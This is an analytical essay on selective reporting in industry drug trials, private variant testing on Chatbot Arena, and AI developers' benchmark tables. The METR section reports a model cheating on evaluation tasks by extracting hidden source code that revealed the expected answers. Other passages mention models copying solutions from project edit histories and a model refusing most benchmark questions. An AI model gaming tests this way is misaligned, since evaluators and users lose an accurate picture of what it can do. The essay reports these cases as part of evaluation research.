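Comparisons with other sponsors give mixed results. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, pointed out that only 20 of the 28 non-inferiority and equivalence trials without industry funding in the same sample (71 percent) were favourable. But in their own collection of 175 comparisons from 1993 to 2009, 145 (83 percent) were favourable, and the source of funding made no important difference. They called the design very "safe" for sponsors of any kind. Their evidence suggests that a good part of the 96.5 percent comes from the type of test. This counts as judging bias only if the margin is wider than patients would accept.

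### Whether companies just pick winners

Companies may legitimately get positive results more often because large trials are expensive, and a company usually pays for one only after smaller trials have gone well. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis in which 85 percent of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50 percent of government-funded trials. The industry trials tended to come at later stages, when researchers already know more about a drug. A company that drops weak drugs early will have a better record partly because the drugs it continues to test are better.

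The FDA's files allow a direct test of this explanation for antidepressants. If companies could reliably tell which trials would succeed, most of the 74 trials should have succeeded. About half did, although all 12 drugs were good enough to win approval. Foresight can't explain a published success rate of 94 percent when the rate in the FDA's files was 51 percent. But antidepressants may be an unusually hard case because their effects are small. Turner and colleagues note that similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs also found reporting bias, but less of it.

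Foresight also doesn't easily explain the antipsychotic results. If olanzapine is better than risperidone and both companies know it, Lilly should run the trial and Janssen should not. Both can reasonably expect to win only if they disagree about which drug is better, or if each can design a trial that favors its own drug.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. For example, if 60 percent of the other studies had favourable efficacy results, about 76 percent of the sponsored ones would.

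The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and followed them up properly. They were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that standard assessments can't explain this "industry bias".

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The usual checks do not cover whether the rival drug was given at a fair dose, so bias of that kind could well remain after them, but so could the effect of honest case selection. If companies sponsor more promising drugs than universities and governments do, their studies will be favourable more often even without bias. The 1.27 contains both effects, and nothing in the review separates them.

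One of its smaller findings, based on only six papers, is harder to attribute to good choices of drug. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. A company that only tests drugs likely to work should have no need to write conclusions that go beyond its data.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, examined psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs under different sponsors. The drugs appeared substantially more effective when their own makers paid for the trial. A company's skill in choosing which drugs to develop can't explain this gap, because the drugs being compared were the same whoever the sponsor was.

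The trial features that Oostrom could observe did not explain the gap, but publication bias explained an important part of it. This counts somewhat against the mechanisms in the previous sections, such as dose and choice of patients, at least as far as the published reports describe them. The role of publication bias fits the antidepressant files, in which 22 of the 36 disappointing trials were never published.

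The defence also conflicts with what doctors call the uncertainty principle, that a patient should enter a randomised trial only if there is real doubt about which treatment is better. If a company was nearly sure of winning, half of its volunteers took a drug that it expected to be worse, and the company learned little from the trial. Flacco and colleagues note that when researchers face real doubt, the new treatment has traditionally proved superior in only about half of trials.

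### What registration changed

The FDA could always see failed trials that doctors generally could not. Public registration is an attempt to give everyone the same list of trials. Before a trial begins, its sponsor files an entry describing it and its primary outcome. Readers can then see whether results are missing or an article features a different outcome.

The US government launched its public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and provided for a public database of results.

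The 30 newer antidepressant trials give a rough idea of the effect of registration. Turner and colleagues list a public registry number for 22 of them, including 8 that failed. All 8 failures were published, although 2 appeared only in the misleading joint article. Of the 7 failures without a number, 6 were never published. The difference is striking, but registration may not have caused it. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and the unregistered trials may have been older. Turner and colleagues also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of the improvement without new rules.

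Enforcement has been weak. When the follow-up appeared in January 2022, more than $5 billion in fines had accrued under the 2007 law, and the government had not collected them. Many journals that officially required registration still published trials whose sponsors had registered them late or not at all. Turner and colleagues preferred Registered Reports, but few major medical journals had adopted the format.

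Better compliance would reveal more of the trials that were run, and Oostrom's results suggest that registering trials in advance may reduce the advantage sponsors gain from selective publication. Registration does much less to prevent unfair comparisons. A company can register a trial on time, give the rival drug at a poor dose, set a generous non-inferiority margin and publish every result as planned. In the sample that Flacco and colleagues studied, sponsors had registered 86 percent of the industry-funded trials, compared with 74 percent of those funded by nonprofit institutions, and the industry trials still favoured the new treatment far more often.

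## Private testing on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. University researchers launched it in May 2023, and within two years it was one of the rankings AI developers most wanted to top. A developer could test many unreleased versions of a model there under code names and publish the score of only one. No public registry like the one for drug trials recorded how many versions a developer had tested.

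### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it anonymously. The visitor votes for one answer or for a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena counts only votes cast before the names are revealed, according to its *FAQ*.

The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β. The chance that model i beats model j is 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)), and the site picks the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. The site then rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their battles, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51 percent.

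The ratings measure what visitors prefer, which can depend on things other than the quality of the answer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operators found in May 2026 that voters in one type of battle favoured whichever model appeared on the left, and adjusted the ratings to account for this.

### Twenty-seven variants from Meta

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The operators removed private battles before publishing their data, so the team could not use these records to measure how much private testing took place. They therefore also collected 5,864 battles directly from the site between January and March 2025, and asked the anonymous models who made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google.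 A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta.

These counts are approximate, since a model's answer about who made it may be wrong. The three months also included the run-up to Llama 4's launch, so other companies may have tested just as heavily before their own launches.

Providers saw the private scores and did not have to publish them, so they could test several variants and report only the best score (best-of-N reporting). Because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, they don't know how much Meta gained from this.

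Both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and others.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. They found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew they could test several variants. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

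The operators are right that private testing was not a secret. But they promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. A small lab could have read the rules without realising that it was allowed to enter ten versions and publish one.

### What the luckiest of 27 gains

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants. Their scores will still differ because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the variants' true strength. This gap grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 variants to about 2.25 for 50.

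The inflation in points therefore depends mainly on how noisy each score is. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Near a 50 percent win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11. Tripling the votes reduces this to about 6. The table shows how much the best score would overstate the model's strength.

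| Equally good variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

In practice the variants usually differ in strength, so private testing also helps the developer find a better one. Suppose the true strengths of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest score will be about 24 points above the variants' average. Roughly 17 of those points are a real advantage and 7 are luck. With 1,000 votes each, the highest score will be about 30 points above average, but only about 13 of those points are a real advantage.

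If the developer releases the variant with the highest score, users get whatever part of the gain comes from a better model, and only the part due to luck inflates the published score.

Singh and colleagues also simulated two families of models in which the weaker family ranked higher because its developer tested several variants while the other developer submitted only one. This ranking is correct if the weaker family's released model really is better than the other developer's model. It is still unfair if the second developer didn't know it could test several variants too, but that is a separate problem from an inflated score.

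### Two copies of the same model

To measure the effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in March 2025 without telling the operators that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models ranked between them.

The 95 percent confidence intervals extended about 20 points either side of each score. With that much noise, more than a quarter of the time two identical models would get scores at least 17 points apart. The operators therefore objected that the result was ordinary statistical noise. It was, but that doesn't answer the paper's point, because best-of-N works by exploiting noise. The experiment showed that noise alone could move a model past four competitors.

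However, the 17-point gap is between the luckier and unluckier copies, so a developer who published the better score would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two. With this much noise, the expected gain from testing two identical copies is about 6 points.

The team also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time, so one version was probably better at winning votes. But the paper describes these scores as "the extreme ends" of the results, so the gap may partly reflect selection by the researchers.

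### One hundred points or eleven

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. The original paper included a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena, because it drew random scores around a mean of 1,200 and plotted the highest. LMArena said the spread of those scores was arbitrary, and that choosing another spread could have produced any other result.

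The operators ran a simulation that started from real Arena data and used identical variants, and they reported a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table above gives 14 for the same case, but 11 is plausible because the table's calculation ignores ties, which make scores less noisy.

The revised paper simulates individual votes and reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although its summary of findings still gives about 100 points from ten. For the best of 20 scores to be 50 points above average, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. This is more than twice the noise in a real score based on 1,000 votes, so on the actual leaderboard most of a 50-point gain would have to come from real differences between variants. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same objection to the original simulation, which mixed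 real differences with luck.

The operators' figure of 11 points is a reasonable estimate of the luck involved, unlike the figure of 100. But 11 points still matters on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other.

LMArena also pointed out that a released model keeps collecting votes from new users, which shrinks the inflation in its score. Suppose the best of 27 equally good variants has 3,000 votes and a score that is 13 points too high. The next 3,000 votes don't depend on its earlier luck, so they bring the inflation down to about 6 points. After 9,000 new votes in total, it is about 3 points.

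This is a good defence of scores that have been on the leaderboard for months. It is much weaker for a score on launch day, when the press and potential customers are most interested and few new votes have arrived. The operators could remove the inflation immediately by discarding the votes from private testing when they rate the released model.

### More variants, more data

Private testing also gives developers prompts from real users that they can use for training, an advantage that fresh votes don't remove. Each variant receives its own prompts, and when Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

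To see how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples taken from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent with the most, a relative gain of 112 percent. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, which suggests that the Arena data made the models better at pleasing Arena users but not better overall.

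LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI model, with no human votes, so the 112 percent figure doesn't directly measure leaderboard performance. That is fair, although the paper cites a correlation of 98.6 percent between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena prompts raises a model's Arena rating, but it doesn't show by how many points.

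Another disagreement, about how much of the data went to open models, arose mostly from different definitions of "open". The operators disputed the claim that open-source models accounted for 8.8 percent, and put the share for open models at 40.9 percent. The revised paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model but not everything used to make it. Together these make 38.6 percent, which is close to the operators' figure.

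### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 it emerged that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised the ranked version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

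LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could judge the answers for themselves. It also said it would add the public version to the leaderboard and tighten its policy.

The experimental version's score may have been accurate, but it measured a model that the public could not download. The operators' argument that private testing helps developers find their best model works only if the developer then releases that model. Fresh votes on the experimental version would only have measured the wrong model more precisely.

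### The rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, still lets developers test multiple variants anonymously before a release. The previous version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, did too. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each variant, gives the results privately to the developer and removes the variant from the site. The developer can also withdraw a variant before then. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it completes the test and publishes the score, whatever it is.

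Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough fresh votes after its release. This policy is broader than the operators' original plan, which applied only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. But the plan required 2,000 fresh votes, while the current policy doesn't specify a number.

Arena also has a rule to prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode. A developer that wants a score for a model shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one.

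The policy does not require anyone to disclose how many variants a developer tested, and the changelog records no such requirement up to October 26, 2026. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score permanently and limiting each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither recommendation.

Outsiders can see which models reached the public leaderboard, but they can't easily work out from the votes how many were tested privately. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but models that never appeared on the leaderboard would be labelled "anonymous". The current policy promises to publish only "a fraction" of the data collected on the site.

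### Correcting a score

A reader who knows the number of variants can roughly correct the score by subtracting the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum for that number of variants (about 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50). The standard error is the half-width of the 95 percent confidence interval divided by 1.96. For example, a score of 1,400 with an interval of 10 points either side has a standard error of about 5. If it was the best of 27, the corrected score is about 1,390.

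If some of the votes came after release, the reader should multiply the correction by the square root of the share that came before. With a quarter of the votes from private testing, the correction in the example falls from 10 points to 5. The correction should also be smaller if the variants differed in strength, because part of the winner's lead was then real.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the variants' scores are independent. This is roughly true on Chatbot Arena, where different voters judge each variant on different prompts, but less so on a fixed benchmark, where similar variants tend to miss the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 such variants may need the same allowance for selection as 5 to 19 independent ones.

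If the number of variants is unknown, a reader can follow Yang and Chen and ask how many hidden variants would make the lead unconvincing. Suppose two models have ratings with standard errors of 6 points each. If the leader's developer tested only one variant, a lead of 14 points is enough to conclude at the 5 percent level that the leader is better, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence even without hidden testing. A lead of 20 points is still convincing if there were up to seven equally noisy variants, and 27 variants would require a lead of about 23.

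Arena says it now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model, which makes it easier to see when a lead is too small to matter. The range comes from the confidence intervals, so it doesn't account for hidden variants. It also doesn't correct for the luck that the top model in a noisy ranking has probably had, even if every developer entered only one model. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this luck alone inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points on 14 fixed benchmarks.

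None of these corrections works well if the developer used the first private scores to design later variants. The number of variants then no longer measures how extensive the search was, because each new variant builds on the results of earlier votes. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that a leaderboard ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that they chose all of them before seeing any results.

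## Benchmark scores reported by AI developers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores for skills such as programming and mathematics. A developer that runs a benchmark on its own model chooses the test conditions, and readers see only the results it publishes. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, an outside operator collects users' votes and calculates the ratings.

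OpenAI published a table of benchmark scores with its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. Excluding safety tests, the table in *GPT-6 Astra* has 34 rows, 26 of which include a score for at least one other company's model. Astra leads in 20 of those 26, ties in one and trails in five. OpenAI deserves some credit for including the five in which Astra trails. The announcement's introduction is more selective. It highlights scores of 98, 99.9 and 100 percent on three benchmarks and mentions none on which Astra trails.

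### Who reports the scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2 percent of these pairs, only one party had reported a score.

That party was usually someone other than the developer. Developers were the only source for about 15 percent of scores on agentic benchmarks, which give models tasks with many steps, and for under 1 percent on safety benchmarks. For OpenAI's GPT-5, only 27 of 213 results came from the developer. Even so, hardly any score has a second one to check it against.

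To repeat a test, people need to know its settings. Reuel and colleagues looked for a few basic ones, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, outsiders gave an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, while developers gave 0.0 percent.

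Those 180 pairs would be useful for checking whether developers get higher scores for their own models than outsiders do. Reuel and colleagues compare how well the two sides documented their scores, but their findings don't include the size or direction of any gap between the scores. They did find that scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported comparable scores for the same model.

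Some of the largest disagreements are between outsiders, who have no obvious reason to inflate a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent. Meta released the model in several sizes, and the gap is so wide that the two may have tested different ones. Scores from a developer and an outsider could also differ for reasons other than bias.

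*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a developer's score with an independent one. Google reported 71.8 percent for a Gemini model on MMLU, an older knowledge test, which was 6.6 points higher than the 65.2 percent outside researchers got with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. But Cummins-Mburu and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate selective reporting, so we can infer little from it about the typical gap, which remains unknown.

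Many tables also mix scores from different sources. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined technical reports on 40 open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed. Only eight teams reran the rival models under one set of conditions, and only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party.

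### What stands behind one number

A developer first has to choose which version of the model to test. The version of Astra that scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, lacked the safeguards OpenAI adds before release. The released version refuses such work. The score is useful to someone worried about what the technology can do, but it does not describe the product customers get.

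OpenAI discloses this, but other developers have been less open about which version they tested. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks. A table of such results can combine scores that no single model achieved.

The choice of benchmark can also favour new models. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, includes only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models can each answer half of all questions, and whether one can answer a question is independent of whether the other can. On a test made only of questions the first model failed, the first model would score 0 percent and the second 50 percent.

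Developers also choose the effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's table gives "the maximum at any effort", which is best-of-N with a handful of settings. Allowing more attempts at each task also raises a score. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. OpenAI's table uses the lower figure.

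Four attempts raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 55.9 percent to 68.7 percent. If every task had been equally hard, Sol would have reached 96 percent. It fell short because it could not solve some tasks however often it tried. Extra attempts therefore inflate a score most when a model's failures are partly bad luck.

Turn limits can also affect scores. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from recent software flaws and allowed each model 300 turns. Sol scored 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0 percent, which is about seven times Sol's lower score and about 3.4 times its higher one. OpenAI reports the 5.5 percent score in its table and explains in a footnote that the turn limit caused it.

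The table did not always have 5.5. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI changed several scores after first publishing it. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. A later version of the page has 87.8 again. Most of the percentages in that row match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so the first drop was probably four problems.

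OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy saw possible "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions to maximise the score. The score changes are weak evidence of that because they went in both directions. OpenAI raised two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark and briefly doubled Sol's score on the new ExploitBench, which made Astra's lead look smaller.

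A bigger problem is that readers could not tell why any of the numbers had changed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch, while the model and test software are still changing. He wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score.

Some changes were also too small to matter, such as the rise in Astra's score on one coding test from 57.7 to 57.9 percent. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues gave leading models the same everyday tasks each day for two weeks in August 2026, and the top three often swapped places.

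### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs it, scores models on how efficiently they finish the levels compared with human players. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games using two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize reports the results at each level of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

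| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. Choosing the highest score at any effort, as OpenAI does, added less than two points to the Provider Adapter average of 98.3, while the choice of harness added 37 points.

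OpenAI had argued for these settings before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and compressing old conversations raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products. They are arguably also fairer for comparisons with people, since human players remember their reasoning from the previous move.

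ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, should be able to solve the games with that interface. It now reports both scores.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the benchmark has almost no room left to measure improvement. That is true with the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize agrees that Astra "clears this bar". With the Standard harness, Astra still misses more than a third of the available score. ARC Prize adds that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and a narrow scope.

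The choice of harness matters more when comparing models. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9 percent next to Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got that score with the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same unequal comparison. With reasoning preserved, the nearest figure for Sol is 38.3 percent, on the public games. Astra scores much higher than Sol either way.

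Its lead over Claude Opus 5 is less certain. OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 30.2 percent, but according to TNW, Nvidia built a harness with which the same model cleared every level. A near-perfect score on this benchmark can therefore depend heavily on the software around the model. Nvidia's harness may have given more help than the Provider Adapter does, so the results don't show that the two models are equally good.

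OpenAI examined the harness because it was puzzled by Sol's low score. Developers naturally investigate a disappointing score more closely than a good one. If they correct only the mistakes that lowered their scores, the published scores will be too high on average, even if every correction is right.

### Three ways to score a cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

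METR normally counts such an attempt as a failure, and by that rule Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. With the same set of answers, leaving these attempts out raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

The estimates are so far apart partly because very long tasks are scarce. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. A model that solved two of five such tasks honestly, cheated on two and failed one would have a success rate of 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the cheating attempts are left out, and 80 percent if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so these tasks would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

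Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. A model probably cheats more on tasks it finds difficult, so leaving out those attempts removes likely failures from the denominator. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of its long tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing grade rather than how often it can solve the task honestly.

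METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer that reported only one could have defended its choice, and readers would not have known that the others existed.

METR was also not fully independent of OpenAI. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. But it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

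### Broken tests and leaked answers

Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, and AI developers soon used it as a standard measure of programming ability.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct fixes, which makes scores too low. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which makes scores too high.

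About 82 of the 500 tasks therefore had faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct fix and the other 418 tasks were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score 83.6 percent. The best score had already risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, according to the Chinese edition of OpenAI's announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026). Under those assumptions, only 2.7 percentage points were left for honest improvement.

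These two errors won't cancel out when comparing models, because some models have seen more of the answers than others. If two equally skilled models can each fix 70 percent of the sound tasks, both would score about 59 percent on the whole benchmark without leaks. If one has memorised the original solutions to half of the tasks, including half of the faulty ones, it would score about 79 percent.

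A faulty task can serve as an accidental known-bad case, because its tests may reject a correct fix that differs in some detail from the one the project's programmers wrote. A model should usually fail such a task unless it has memorised the programmers' fix, so a high score on the 82 faulty tasks would be a sign of leaked answers.

The audit probably missed some faults that raise scores. Tests that accept incorrect fixes are most likely in tasks that models usually pass, but OpenAI examined tasks that they usually failed. As with the ARC-AGI-3 harness, OpenAI looked for an explanation where its models had done badly.

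OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict and others too vague or misleading, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' edit histories.

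Outsiders who run a benchmark themselves have to decide how to handle such faults. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research institute Epoch AI, rates the benchmark of that name "Flawed". Epoch uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores are not directly comparable with developers' scores or with some of its own earlier ones.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret reduces leaks, but someone still has access to them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which Epoch built, and neither disclosed the arrangement until OpenAI announced a strong score for its o3 model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Outsiders had no good way to check whether OpenAI kept this promise, but Branford and Kraft give no evidence that it was broken, so their argument that such behaviour invalidates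 the very idea of AI evaluation goes too far.

### What a missing score means

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose 100 AI models have taken a benchmark, with 20 models at each of the scores 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Developers can withhold a score but can't lie about it. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume each model had the average score of 50, so developers whose models scored 90 or 70 would do better to publish.

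The unpublished scores would then average 30, which would give developers with a 50 a reason to publish. The remaining scores would average 20, so developers with a 30 would publish as well. Only scores of 10 would stay unpublished, and buyers could correctly infer that a model without a published score had scored 10.

This argument depends on buyers knowing that every model took the test. Suppose instead that only half of them did, for reasons unrelated to their ability, and buyers can't tell which half. The 50 untested models have an average ability of 50, and ten tested models have each of the five scores. If developers with a 30 or a 10 stay silent, there are 70 silent models, with an average of

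(50 × 50 + 10 × 30 + 10 × 10) / 70 ≈ 41.

Buyers treat a model with no published score as though it had scored 41, even if it actually scored 10. A developer with a 50 therefore gains by publishing, while a developer with a 30 would lose by it. If 90 of the 100 models had taken the test, buyers would treat silence as a score of about 24, and only developers with a 10 would withhold their scores. The more likely a developer is to have run the test, the lower the score buyers infer from its silence.

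For most benchmarks, a missing score is weak evidence that the model did badly. Reuel and colleagues covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and only 1.4 percent of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs have a published score. Many of the models are old or minor, and many of the tests would make no sense for them.

The gaps in a launch table deserve more attention, because the developer has already judged the benchmark worth reporting. OpenAI's table has no score for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, in 18 of the 34 rows. A footnote attributes three of these gaps to the model refusing most of the questions. Another is in Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, where TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads with 70 to Astra's 67. OpenAI may have left that score out, or the score may not have been available when OpenAI prepared the table.

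A missing score for one of OpenAI's own models is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could easily have tested it. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the table gives Astra 57.2 percent, behind three Claude models with scores of 63.6 to 65.0, and leaves Sol's score blank without explanation. OpenAI may have left the score out because Sol did about as well as its successor, which would be embarrassing, or it may not have run the test. The table doesn't show which.

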